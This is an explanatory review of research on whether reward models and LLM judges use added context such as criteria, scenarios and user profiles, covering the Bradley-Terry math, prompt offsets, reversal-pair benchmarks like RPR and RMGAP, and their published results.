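# Do reward models use added context? The evidence on context sensitivity in language-model preference judgments

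## Reward models, added context and what counts as using it

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Most are language models with a small modification. Developers use them mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chat assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The scores can also be used to pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data or replace human graders in an evaluation.

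A preference model takes two responses and picks the better one. Any reward model can serve as a preference model by scoring both responses and comparing the scores.

But which response is better often depends on facts that the prompt leaves out. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that the better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Developers can add such facts to the reward model's input. Whether the scores then change as they should is an empirical question, and to interpret the evidence, readers need to know roughly where the scores come from and which changes in them are meaningful.

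### From pairs of responses to scores

The training data usually consist of comparisons: a prompt x, a response that a person chose and a response that the person rejected. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If each strength is written as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

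P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, Δ. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer y₁, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is 1.31 when Δ is −1, meaning the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. It is 0.31 when Δ is +1 and 0.05 when Δ is +3, so a pair that the model already orders confidently changes the model very little. This is one reason the model may not learn to use context.

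Reward models compute scores in different ways. A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer. The language model turns the whole input into a list of numbers at the last position in the text, and the added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The prompt, context and response all pass through the same network, so context can affect the score, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

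A generative judge needs no new layer. Its user asks a language model for a verdict in words. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the model to compare two assistants' answers, explain itself briefly and finish with A, B or a tie. Other judges rate one response at a time. The method of getting a score out of a judge matters a good deal. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested reward models on requests that each call for a particular style of answer, and the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordered 66.81% of pairs correctly with one scoring method and 43.77% when it rated each response separately. (Their measure counts a tie as an error, which probably explains how a model can do worse than a coin.)

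The third type, the implicit reward model, comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. A reward is still there to read off:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. A response scores high if training has made it more probable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that these rewards tend to generalize worse than scalar ones, even when both types share the same data, loss and starting model, because implicit rewards rely more on the particular words of a response. Raising the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower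 it. Zhou and Li's results are consistent with this. Among the Tülu 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the scalar reward model scored 62.68% on their pairs and the DPO model scored 55.38%, where 50% is chance.

### The prompt offset

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only a difference of scores, and this has an awkward consequence. Take any reward model and add to its scores an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. Then

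[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The offset c(x) cancels in any comparison between responses to the same prompt, so it does not change the training penalty, the ranking of the responses or the accuracy on pairs. Comparisons therefore cannot determine c(x). Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards that differ only by such an offset as equivalent, and show that they lead to the same optimal language model in RLHF. DPO depends on this, because its derivation contains a term that is impractical to compute, and that term drops out only because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

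The network processes added context as part of the prompt, so the offset can vary with the context too. A reward model could score every answer 1.5 points higher whenever the input mentions an expert, without increasing the loss on any training pair.

Large offsets do occur in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 validation set, the share between prompts was 34% to 64% for six open reward models and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. But the offset carries some useful information. When the task was to keep the top 30% of a pool of responses to many different prompts, on the related HelpSteer data, subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on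 a 0–4 helpfulness scale.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, also found structure that the theory does not guarantee. A simple linear model could predict, from the prompt alone, a fair part of the average score that a given language model would receive. They speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes the network towards one common scale. Some training methods restrict the offset on purpose, for example by fitting the scores to absolute ratings, so that a shift away from the rated level is penalised. The offset still doesn't affect comparisons within a single prompt, because it shifts every response's score equally.

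### Kinds of added context

Pitis and colleagues write x for the user's request and z for the added context. They argue for supplying this context by first noting that human annotators agree with one another on only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets. They suggest this is partly because annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and guess differently. They also argue that many or most preference judgments are not "basic", the economist Amartya Sen's term for value judgments that are supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances.

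Context comes in several forms:

- A criterion names what to value, such as a formal tone or attention to economic effects. Several criteria make a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic: score the response on each criterion, multiply by the criterion's weight and add up.
- A scenario describes the situation behind the request. One of Pitis and colleagues' examples is an essay on pineapple pizza, which a student needs either for a nutrition class or for a business competition.
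- A system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions for a whole application.
- A user profile describes a person. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, use profiles with about 200 statements of a person's values and four of preferred style.
- Preference examples are comparisons with known answers, from which the model has to work out the standard. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) supplies between 1 and 64 of them.
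- A source document is what a summary or an answer has to agree with.
- Earlier conversation may settle what "it" refers to, or contain an instruction that still applies.

These forms of context leave the reward model with very different amounts of work. A criterion often comes close to describing the better response, while a model given a profile of 200 statements may have to find the one that is relevant to the question. Pitis and colleagues point out that the context could even state which response is preferred. Every prediction would then be right because whoever wrote the context had already judged the responses.

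Whether reward models use added context matters in practice because developers expect one model to serve many users and applications. An early open example is the conditional reward model that Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe in the *InternLM2 Technical Report*. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and the usual remedy was to train a separate reward model for each. Cai and colleagues instead trained one model on up to 2.4 million comparisons from dialogue, poetry, coding, mathematics and other fields, with different system prompts for different kinds of preference. During reinforcement learning, they put the appropriate system prompt before each exchange that the reward model scored, but did not show that prompt to the language model being trained. If system prompts did not affect such a reward model's scores, it would apply one blended standard everywhere, and the scores could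 still look normal.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks why looking something up in a hash table takes about the same time however large the table is. One correct answer is plain and uses an analogy with numbered lockers, while another is dense and discusses load factors and collision handling. Suppose also that the plain answer is better for a novice and the dense one for an expert. The table gives invented scores from three reward models, with the gap calculated as the plain answer's score minus the dense one's. The three models' scores agree for the novice.

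| Model | Novice: plain / dense | Gap | Expert: plain / dense | Gap | Chance that the expert prefers plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | 2.0 / 1.0 | +1.0 | 3.5 / 2.5 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Smaller gap | 2.0 / 1.0 | +1.0 | 2.2 / 2.0 | +0.2 | 55% |
| Reversal | 2.0 / 1.0 | +1.0 | 1.4 / 2.6 | −1.2 | 23% |

In the shared-shift model, the word "expert" raises both scores by 1.5. The model's judgment between the two answers depends on the gap between their scores, which this prompt offset leaves unchanged. Someone who looked only at the plain answer's score would mistake the offset for a strong response to context.

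The smaller-gap model's judgment has changed in the right direction, but it still picks the wrong answer for the expert, so a count of correct choices would not distinguish it from the shared-shift model. The two would have different effects in training. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimal language model implies that RLHF multiplies the odds of the plain answer over the dense one by e^(Δ/β), where β now sets how strongly training holds the language model to its starting point. With β = 1, the shared-shift model's gap of +1.0 multiplies the odds by 2.7, while the smaller-gap model's gap of +0.2 multiplies them by only 1.2. The reversal model multiplies them by 0.3 and is the only one of the three that would train a language model to give experts the dense answer.

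In Pitis and colleagues' framework, the ideal gap without context is the average of the gaps under each possible context, weighted by how likely each context is. (Ordinary RLHF does not average in quite this way, as they note.) If 70% of the people who ask are novices, the reversal model's gaps average 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−1.2) = +0.34, so the plain answer wins. That is a sensible default, although it is the wrong answer for the 30% who are experts. A reward model shows context neglect if it still prefers the plain answer after the input has identified an expert. Pitis and colleagues built datasets entirely out of cases where the context reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

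### Three separate questions

Studies often use "sensitivity" or "steerability" for three different questions: whether a reward model responds to context at all, whether it responds correctly, and whether it ignores context that should not matter. These questions need different tests, and their answers can differ for the same model.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a judge reacts to added context and whether it keeps its verdict when it should. They studied 13 language models as judges of whether a user's request is safe, and counted how often each judge's verdict flipped when they added context. Flips alone are weak evidence that a judge uses context, since a judge that answered at random would flip half the time, so they also checked the verdicts against human labels. For the second test, they used a wrong-context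 control, giving the judge context that belonged to other items in the dataset.

Alloula and colleagues gave judges a short explanation of the unfamiliar term in each of 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by 0.06, and explanations taken from other items did no notable harm. When the researchers changed the definition of "safe", however, the judges mostly kept to their old verdicts. Context had much more effect when it filled a gap in a judge's knowledge than when it went against the judge's training. The judges gave verdicts on single requests rather than choosing between two responses, so the figures do not carry over to reward models, but the same design could be used to test them.

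Zhou and Li similarly distinguish sensitivity to a request's content from consistency across paraphrases of it. Each of their items has four responses, and each response is the right choice for one version of the request. They call a model consistent if it ranks the responses the same way for three paraphrases of a request. Consistency is valuable only in a model that also changes its ranking when it should, because a reward model that ignored the request entirely would rank the four responses the same way every time. It would score 100% on consistency but get exactly half of the pairs right.

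Verdicts also carry less information than gaps. Flip counts and accuracy figures miss the effect of the word "expert" on the smaller-gap model above, because its verdict stayed the same. Researchers can report the change in the gap directly for a scalar reward model, but for a judge that writes only "A" or "B", they have to sample the verdict many times or look at the probabilities behind it.

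## Tests in which the context reverses the right answer

Plain accuracy is poor evidence that a reward model uses context, because the response that is better under the stated context is often better without it too. Reversal pairs avoid this problem by combining one prompt and two responses with two contexts, each of which makes a different response the better one. A model that ignores the context scores the same response higher both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy over any number of pairs is therefore 50%, whatever its biases. A bias toward long answers, for example, raises its accuracy under one context and lowers it by the same amount under the other.

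Accuracy reliably above 50% must therefore come from the context. This holds only if the test scores both halves of each pair, or at least picks halves at random, and counts a tie as half right. Published tests don't always meet these conditions.

### The net reversal rate

Accuracy is slightly awkward to read on these tests, since a score of 50% means no use of context at all. A small calculation moves the zero point to where it belongs. Suppose a model is right under both contexts in a share R of the pairs, wrong under both in a share W, and right under only one in the remaining share S. A split pair earns half credit, so accuracy is a = R + S/2. Because R + W + S = 1,

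2a − 1 = (2R + S) − (R + W + S) = R − W.

This difference, R − W, is the net reversal rate. An accuracy of 0.773 gives a net rate of 54.6%. Subtracting W corrects for luck, because a judge that flips a coin gets 25% of pairs right under both contexts and 25% wrong under both, for a net rate of zero. Accuracy alone doesn't determine R. At 0.773, R could be as low as about 55%, if the model never gets both halves of a pair wrong, or as high as about 77%, if it never gets only one half right.

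*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI assistants apply a remembered preference at the right moment, uses an equivalent measure. Each pair has one situation in which the assistant should use the preference and one in which it shouldn't. The score is the rate of use in the first kind of situation minus the rate in the second, so an assistant that always or never uses the preference scores 0.

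Let Δ₁ be the reward gap (response 1's score minus response 2's) under the context that favours response 1, and Δ₂ the gap under the context that favours response 2. The model's general lean towards response 1 is m = (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2, and d = (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 is how far the context moves the gap to either side of that lean. The model is right under both contexts only if d > |m|. In the hash-table example, the smaller-gap model had gaps of +1.0 and +0.2, so m = 0.6 and d = 0.4, and it preferred response 1 under both contexts. The reversal model had gaps of +1.0 and −1.2, so m = −0.1 and d = 1.1, and it was right under both.

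A reversal test is easier when the two responses are about equally good in general, because the model then has only a weak preference without the context, and the context can reverse it more easily. Whoever builds the test largely decides how close the responses are in quality, so scores on different reversal tests are not directly comparable.

### How the RPR pairs were made

The best-known test of this kind is the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset of Pitis and colleagues. Its two versions share the same prompts and responses, but the context is a criterion in RPR Criteria and a scenario in RPR Scenarios.

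Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write nearly everything. They began with 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, leaving out those with an explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose two criteria from a shortlist of categories such as scientific rigor, cultural sensitivity or humor, then wrote one response to satisfy each criterion. They instructed it to choose criteria that reasonable people might really hold and to write two high-quality responses. The criteria also could not be direct opposites, so if one concerned concision, the other could not simply ask for more detail.

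GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed its own output, with instructions to reject anything doubtful, and kept about 32,000 pairs. For each criterion, it wrote a scenario of at most 100 words meant to imply the criterion without stating it. Pitis and colleagues filtered the results again and discarded any pair in which either half failed. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

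Pitis and colleagues also checked 100 random items from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with the label on 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items. This suggests that gross errors are rare, although they had designed the dataset themselves. They acknowledge a drawback of aiming for items on which people would agree, which is that the preferences are rather easy to judge once the context is known.

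The example about pineapple on pizza shows how easy this is. The user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other is coverage of the economic impact on the food industry. The first response mentions vitamin C, manganese and fibre, and credits the invention of the Hawaiian pizza to Sam Panopoulos in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers profits, sales and supply chains. Both responses are a single paragraph instead of the five requested, so the user's request alone gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

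The two scenarios, the nutrition class and the business competition, are only slightly less direct than the criteria. The nutrition scenario mentions "credible nutritional information and historical context", and the business scenario mentions "economic benefits", a phrase that also appears in the business response. A program that only counted shared words would probably get this item right in both scenarios.

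### What models scored in 2024

Pitis and colleagues tested models available at the time, so their figures are a baseline and do not describe current systems. The table gives accuracy with context, followed by the net reversal rate in brackets. Preference Bench does not consist of reversal pairs, so its column gives accuracy without context and then with it.

| Model | RPR Criteria | RPR Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Preference Bench |
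|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.876 (75%) | 0.773 (55%) | 0.655 (31%) | 0.888 → 0.910 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 0.867 (73%) | 0.749 (50%) | 0.679 (36%) | 0.894 → 0.915 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 0.799 (60%) | 0.675 (35%) | 0.644 (29%) | 0.950 → 0.951 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.679 (36%) | 0.634 (27%) | 0.566 (13%) | 0.831 → 0.827 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.850 (70%) | 0.745 (49%) | 0.616 (23%) | 0.883 → 0.898 |
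| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.726 (45%) | 0.669 (34%) | 0.564 (13%) | 0.800 → 0.811 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.925 (85%) | 0.811 (62%) | 0.687 (37%) | 0.916 → 0.929 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.901 (80%) | 0.748 (50%) | 0.640 (28%) | 0.854 → 0.860 |

UltraRM scored 0.523 on RPR without context, close to the 0.5 expected from the test's design, and 0.876 with a criterion. UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary scalar reward models that were not trained to take a separate context, yet both used it on most pairs. Some ability to use context evidently comes from the underlying language model and ordinary preference training.

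Instruction tuning, which trains a raw language model to follow requests, made more difference than size. The base Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.726 on criteria, while the tuned model with 8 billion scored 0.850.

GPT-4 Turbo's measured accuracy is probably a little too low. It rated each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random, which pulls accuracy towards 0.5. If a fifth of its comparisons on scenarios had been ties, its overall accuracy of 0.748 would imply an accuracy of about 0.81 on the rest. Ties affected the Llama models less because their ratings were averages of the possible ratings, weighted by probability, and could be fractional. Llama 3 70B Instruct's lead over GPT-4 Turbo may therefore be partly due to the scoring method.

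### Whether RPR scores both halves

Pitis and colleagues don't state whether they scored both halves of each test pair, but their no-context figures suggest that they scored only one. If they had scored both, a model that gives fixed scores and sees no context would be right exactly once per pair, for an accuracy of 0.500, or lower if ties counted as errors. But UltraRM scored 0.523 without context, and several other models also scored above 0.500. The no-context scores of the table's eight models range from 0.494 to 0.523, which is about the spread to expect from 1,000 coin flips. For training, they did take one half of each pair at random.

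If the test was built the same way, accuracy still estimates the net reversal rate, with some sampling error. UltraRM's net reversal rate of 55% on scenarios has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way. How often a model got both halves of the same pair right, which is the direct evidence that its preference reversed, cannot be determined from the results.

### Looser and tighter links between context and label

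Multifaceted Bench, a dataset another team released at about the same time, gives each user prompt several system prompts, each with its own response. Pitis and colleagues paired the responses into 918 comparisons, counting each response as the better one under its own system prompt. UltraRM scored 0.502 without the system prompt and 0.655 with it, a net 31%, and no model in the table exceeded a net 37%.

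Some of the drop from RPR is probably due to the labels. These responses weren't designed to be worse under each other's system prompts, so a good answer written for one prompt might suit the other just as well. Pitis and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the lower agreement. But a version of Mistral RM that they fine-tuned on context reached 0.787, so the labels can't explain all of the other models' shortfall.

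Preference Bench has the opposite weakness. Models score high on its 1,998 items, each of which has a stated criterion. UltraRM, for example, scores 0.910, but it still scores 0.888 when the criterion is removed. GPT-4 wrote the items so that the better response was usually better by any reasonable standard, so the criterion rarely affects which response is right. The formula 2a − 1 would convert 0.910 to 82%, but that figure would be meaningless because the items have no second context under which the answer changes.

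Prometheus-2 was trained on 300,000 examples with criteria. On Preference Bench, whose data resemble its training data, it scored 0.950 with or without the criterion. On RPR Criteria it scored 0.799, behind the two scalar reward models that had no such training. A plausible explanation is that a model learns little about using criteria from examples it can mostly get right without them. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Prometheus-2 also differs from the other two in its design and the rest of its training.

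### RMGAP: four responses and four requests

Zhou and Li's RMGAP, from May 2026, extends the idea from two responses to four. It has 1,097 instances: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety. Each instance pairs four responses to one original request with four tailored requests, one for each response. Two paraphrases of every tailored request bring the total to 13,164 prompts.

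The responses differ mainly in style. Zhou and Li defined five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels, and gave every response a different profile. Any two profiles in an instance differ by at least 8 levels in total across the five scales. Seven language models wrote the responses. A model then received all four responses together and wrote a realistic request for each one that only that response would suit. Its instructions were to avoid naming the style outright. Other language models checked the results' quality, software checked the mathematics and code, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the data by hand.

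Their example from the safety category is about defining armed robbery:

- A user drafting legal documents needs a precise, objective definition. The matching response is formal and two sentences long.
- A user preparing a safety workshop wants to explain armed robbery to teenagers in a way that holds their attention. The matching response is chatty and long.
- A user who wants "just the basics" asks for no legal jargon. The matching response is informal and of moderate length.
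- A user wants a detailed legal analysis that covers offenders' methods and the reasons for severe penalties. The matching response is formal and long.

These items are harder than the pineapple one. The responses for the workshop and for the basics are both casual and free of jargon, and differ mostly in length and organisation. The responses also fit their contexts less closely. The one that should win for the legal analysis lists the elements of the crime but includes little about offenders' methods, so it is the best of the four but not a particularly good answer.

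RMGAP also changes more of the input than RPR does. RPR leaves the user's request unchanged and puts the context next to it, while RMGAP rewrites the request to include the context. A model could therefore do well on RMGAP by reading the request carefully, with no special ability to combine a request with separate information.

Each tailored request comes with three comparisons, between its own response and each of the others. As with a reversal pair, any two responses are compared twice across the four requests, and the right answer is different each time. A model that ignores the differences between the requests would therefore get half of the comparisons right, barring ties. It would also pick the same response for all four requests, so it would choose the best of the four exactly 25% of the time.

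Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, did best on pairs. It chose correctly 69.97% of the time, for a net reversal rate of 40%, well below what several 2024 models achieved on RPR Scenarios. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did best at picking one response out of four. It ranked all four at once and chose correctly 49.27% of the time, barely ahead of Skywork at 49.16%.

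Skywork won 70% of individual comparisons, and it won all three comparisons for a request 49% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have won all three only 34% of the time (0.70³), so its errors evidently cluster on certain requests. This could happen if Skywork recognized what some requests call for and missed it in others, but it could also happen if some items were harder than others.

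Skywork's accuracy also varied by subject, from about 73% in chat and safety to 65.85% in reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that responses containing mathematical derivations or explanations of code can vary less in style, which makes them harder to tell apart.

RM-Mistral-7B performed at chance on RMGAP, scoring 50.01% on pairs and picking the best of four 25.15% of the time. This looks odd next to Pitis and colleagues' figures for the same model (listed in their table as Mistral RM), which were 0.749 on RPR Scenarios and 0.679 on Multifaceted Bench. RMGAP may be too subtle for it, but other reward models of similar size scored 62% to 70%, so a technical fault, such as a wrong input format, is also possible. A rerun would be needed before counting this result as context neglect.

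### How ties push judges below chance

Some generative judges in RMGAP scored far below 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rating each response separately, got 30.00% of pairs right and chose the best of four responses 9.59% of the time. Taken literally, the pairwise result would give a net reversal rate of −40%, as if the model used the requests to systematically pick the wrong response.

The more likely cause is ties, which Zhou and Li counted as errors. Ties are likely when a judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. If t is the share of comparisons that end in a tie and q is the accuracy on the rest, the reported score is (1 − t)q. A judge that ties 40% of the time and otherwise guesses at random scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. A judge that ties 57% of the time and is right in 70% of the remaining comparisons also scores about 30%. With half credit for ties, the first judge would score 50% and the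 second 59%.

Accuracy drops more when the judge has to choose the best of four responses, because the right response must score higher than all three others. A tie for the top score counts as a failure.

Zhou and Li's instructions to the judges probably made ties more common. The judges rated whether a response addressed the query "directly and comprehensively" and whether its information was accurate and useful. All four responses in an instance are supposed to be accurate answers to the same underlying question, so a judge following these instructions has reason to score them similarly. The word "comprehensively" may even lead judges to favour a long response when the user needs a short one. Pitis and colleagues, by contrast, told their judges to rate a response on the given criterion and ignore its overall quality.

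The procedure can change a larger judge's score considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52.51% when it rated responses one at a time and 67.83% when it ranked all four together. Ranking rules out ties, but it also lets the judge compare the responses directly, so ties may not account for the whole difference. Either way, 52.51% is a poor estimate of how well DeepSeek-V3.2 can match a response to a request.

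### Why criteria are easier than scenarios

Every model in the table did worse on scenarios than on criteria, even though the prompts and responses were the same. UltraRM scored 10 percentage points lower and GPT-4 Turbo 15 points lower. The human checkers scored only 2 points lower, 95% compared with 97%, which is within the margin of error for 100 items. So the scenarios contain enough information to decide most cases, and the models don't fully use it.

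Pitis and colleagues offer a way to think about the difference. Let c be the context that really applies and ĉ the context that the model assumes. Let Δ be the true reward gap and Δ̂ the model's. Then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the exact context. The second is the extra error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose the true gap for the business competition is 2.0 in favour of the economic essay. The model's gap is 1.5 when the prompt says to reward economic analysis, and 0.2 when the prompt gives only a vague idea of what the competition requires. With the vague prompt, the total error is 1.8, of which 0.5 comes from judging the essays and 1.3 from inferring the wrong standard.

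A criterion removes most of the guessing. *MiCRo* (2025), which trains personalized reward models on the RPR data, reproduces more of these criteria. For a request to create a house layout in HTML and CSS, the criterion calls for "clear and easy-to-follow instructions for implementing the design". The model only has to check which response contains such instructions, without information about the user or why the instructions matter.

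With a scenario, the model first has to infer what a person in that situation would want. The drop in accuracy from criteria to scenarios is a rough measure of the difficulty this step adds, and probably an underestimate. GPT-4 Turbo was given the criterion and both responses when it wrote each scenario, and the pineapple example shows that a scenario could keep much of the criterion's wording. Real users are unlikely to describe their circumstances in words that match the answer they need.

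Accuracy tends to fall further as the context becomes less direct. Pitis and colleagues' models usually did even worse with a general profile of the user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that models given a user's past choices kept 85.95% of their correct predictions even after the labels on those choices were swapped.

### Synthetic labels and human ones

In both RPR and RMGAP, language models wrote the contexts and the responses, and the label records which response was meant to fit. This makes it easy to produce thousands of reversals, but they are probably more clear-cut than real disagreements, because a response written to satisfy a criterion tends to satisfy it conspicuously. Pitis and colleagues' requirement that both responses be of high quality also makes the reversals clearer, since it leaves the model with little general preference for either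 response. Someone choosing between two real answers may have to weigh a good fit to the context against better overall quality.

The tests also cover only limited kinds of differences. RMGAP deliberately holds correctness constant and varies style, so its 69.97% measures how well a reward model matches tone, length and technical level to a request. It is weak evidence of whether the model would score a drug recommendation lower because the patient is pregnant. RPR varies content more, but it is mostly in English and has only single-turn conversations.

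Tests with human labels are smaller and give lower scores. For *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses to questions about images, one criterion at a time. The students often preferred one response on, say, factual accuracy and the other on expressiveness. This yielded 782 pairs of conflicting criteria, 501 on open-ended tasks and 281 on reasoning problems. The responses were ordinary outputs, not written to fit a criterion. *Multi-Crit* measures how often a judge is right under both criteria, which is R in the formula above and requires no assumption about how errors are distributed. Random guessing scores 25%, and a judge that ignores the criterion scores zero.

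GPT-4o had the best result on open-ended tasks, 44.91%, and o4-mini had the best on reasoning, 65.84%. UltraRM's R on RPR Criteria must be at least 75%, but the comparison is loose because the Multi-Crit judges had to interpret images and because Xiong and colleagues had removed every pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. It is also hard to be right under both criteria. GPT-4o's average accuracy on single criteria was 69.57%, so if its errors were independent, it would be right under both 48% of the time.

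Multi-Crit also measured how often judges ignored the criterion entirely. On open-ended items where the criteria conflicted, UnifiedReward-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, gave the same verdict under every criterion 83.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose model it was built from, did so 63.9% of the time. Training as a judge did not always raise this rate. R1-Reward, another judge built from the same model, gave the same verdict under every criterion 54.4% of the time.

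*RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons in which three annotators all agreed that one response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity, and the other does not. A judge gets credit only if it is right with the responses in either order. Despite its human labels, PrincipleBench is not a reversal test, because its items do not come with a second principle that favours the other response. A model could pick the clearer response without using the principle and still be marked correct.

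## Adding helpful or contradictory context to ordinary benchmarks

Researchers design reversal pairs so that the context determines which response is better. Ordinary preference benchmarks usually don't state a standard, and the response labelled as better tends to be the one most readers would call better anyway. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues added context to several such benchmarks and tested the same models as on RPR. They used context that agreed with the existing labels to test whether it makes a reward model more accurate in everyday use, and context that contradicted the labels to test whether it can override the model's general preferences.

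### Helpful context on three benchmarks

Pitis and colleagues added helpful context to three benchmarks. HHH has about 220 human comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The third, Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. From it, they randomly sampled 1,000 single-turn conversations, excluding ties.

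The researchers wrote one sentence of context for each subset of HHH and RewardBench. For coding problems, the criterion is working code without bugs. Several chat subsets share the criterion that a response be "high quality, relevant, helpful, harmless, detailed". Chatbot Arena has no subsets, so GPT-4 Turbo read each prompt with its two responses and wrote a criterion for that pair. The table shows accuracy without the context and then with it.

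| Model | Chatbot Arena | HHH | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.771 → 0.787 | 0.864 → 0.891 | 0.715 → 0.737 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 0.776 → 0.793 | 0.891 → 0.905 | 0.818 → 0.833 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 0.706 → 0.737 | 0.800 → 0.828 | 0.778 → 0.755 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.642 → 0.685 | 0.643 → 0.706 | 0.636 → 0.670 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.727 → 0.767 | 0.787 → 0.810 | 0.727 → 0.757 |
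| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.606 → 0.690 | 0.688 → 0.783 | 0.719 → 0.733 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.778 → 0.788 | 0.891 → 0.914 | 0.840 → 0.847 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.720 → 0.771 | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.824 → 0.821 |

Most of the gains are a few percentage points. UltraRM's gain on HHH was about six more correct pairs, whereas adding a criterion raised its accuracy on RPR by 35 points. The base version of Llama 3 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had the largest gains. For that model, a sentence about quality may have helped mainly by restating the task.

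Prometheus-2's score on RewardBench fell by 2.3 points, or about 70 pairs, which is probably too large a drop to be due to chance. Its instructions may be partly responsible. They require it to judge strictly by the given rubric and not to evaluate in general, so a narrow criterion could lead it to disregard other evidence about which response is better.

The small gains are not good evidence that the models ignored the context. A model that picks a buggy program over a correct one presumably already prefers correct programs but failed to detect the bug. Adding the requirement that the code have no bugs doesn't help it detect one. Context can correct a model that applied the wrong standard, but on these benchmarks the standard is mostly general quality, which reward models apply by default.

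Context helps much more on benchmarks where judges do poorly without it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs from existing benchmarks and kept the ones likely to mislead a judge, for example because the rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini got only 40.2% of them right. Human annotators wrote a checklist for each request. For a walking tour for elderly people, it could include rest breaks and accessible routes, which the request implies but does not mention. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human checklists than with checklists written by models.

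Ghate and colleagues also found larger gains on EVALUESTEER, where the user's values and style preferences determine the label. Supplying either the values or the style preferences raised accuracy by about 12%, but the best condition was still more than 25% below the study's ceiling.

### Context written by someone who knows the answer

Pitis and colleagues also tried a second kind of criterion on Chatbot Arena. They told GPT-4 Turbo which response the visitor had preferred and asked it to infer the criterion the visitor had probably used. All eight models were more accurate with these inferred criteria than with the guessed ones, by 3 to 10 points. UltraRM's accuracy, for example, rose from 0.787 to 0.858.

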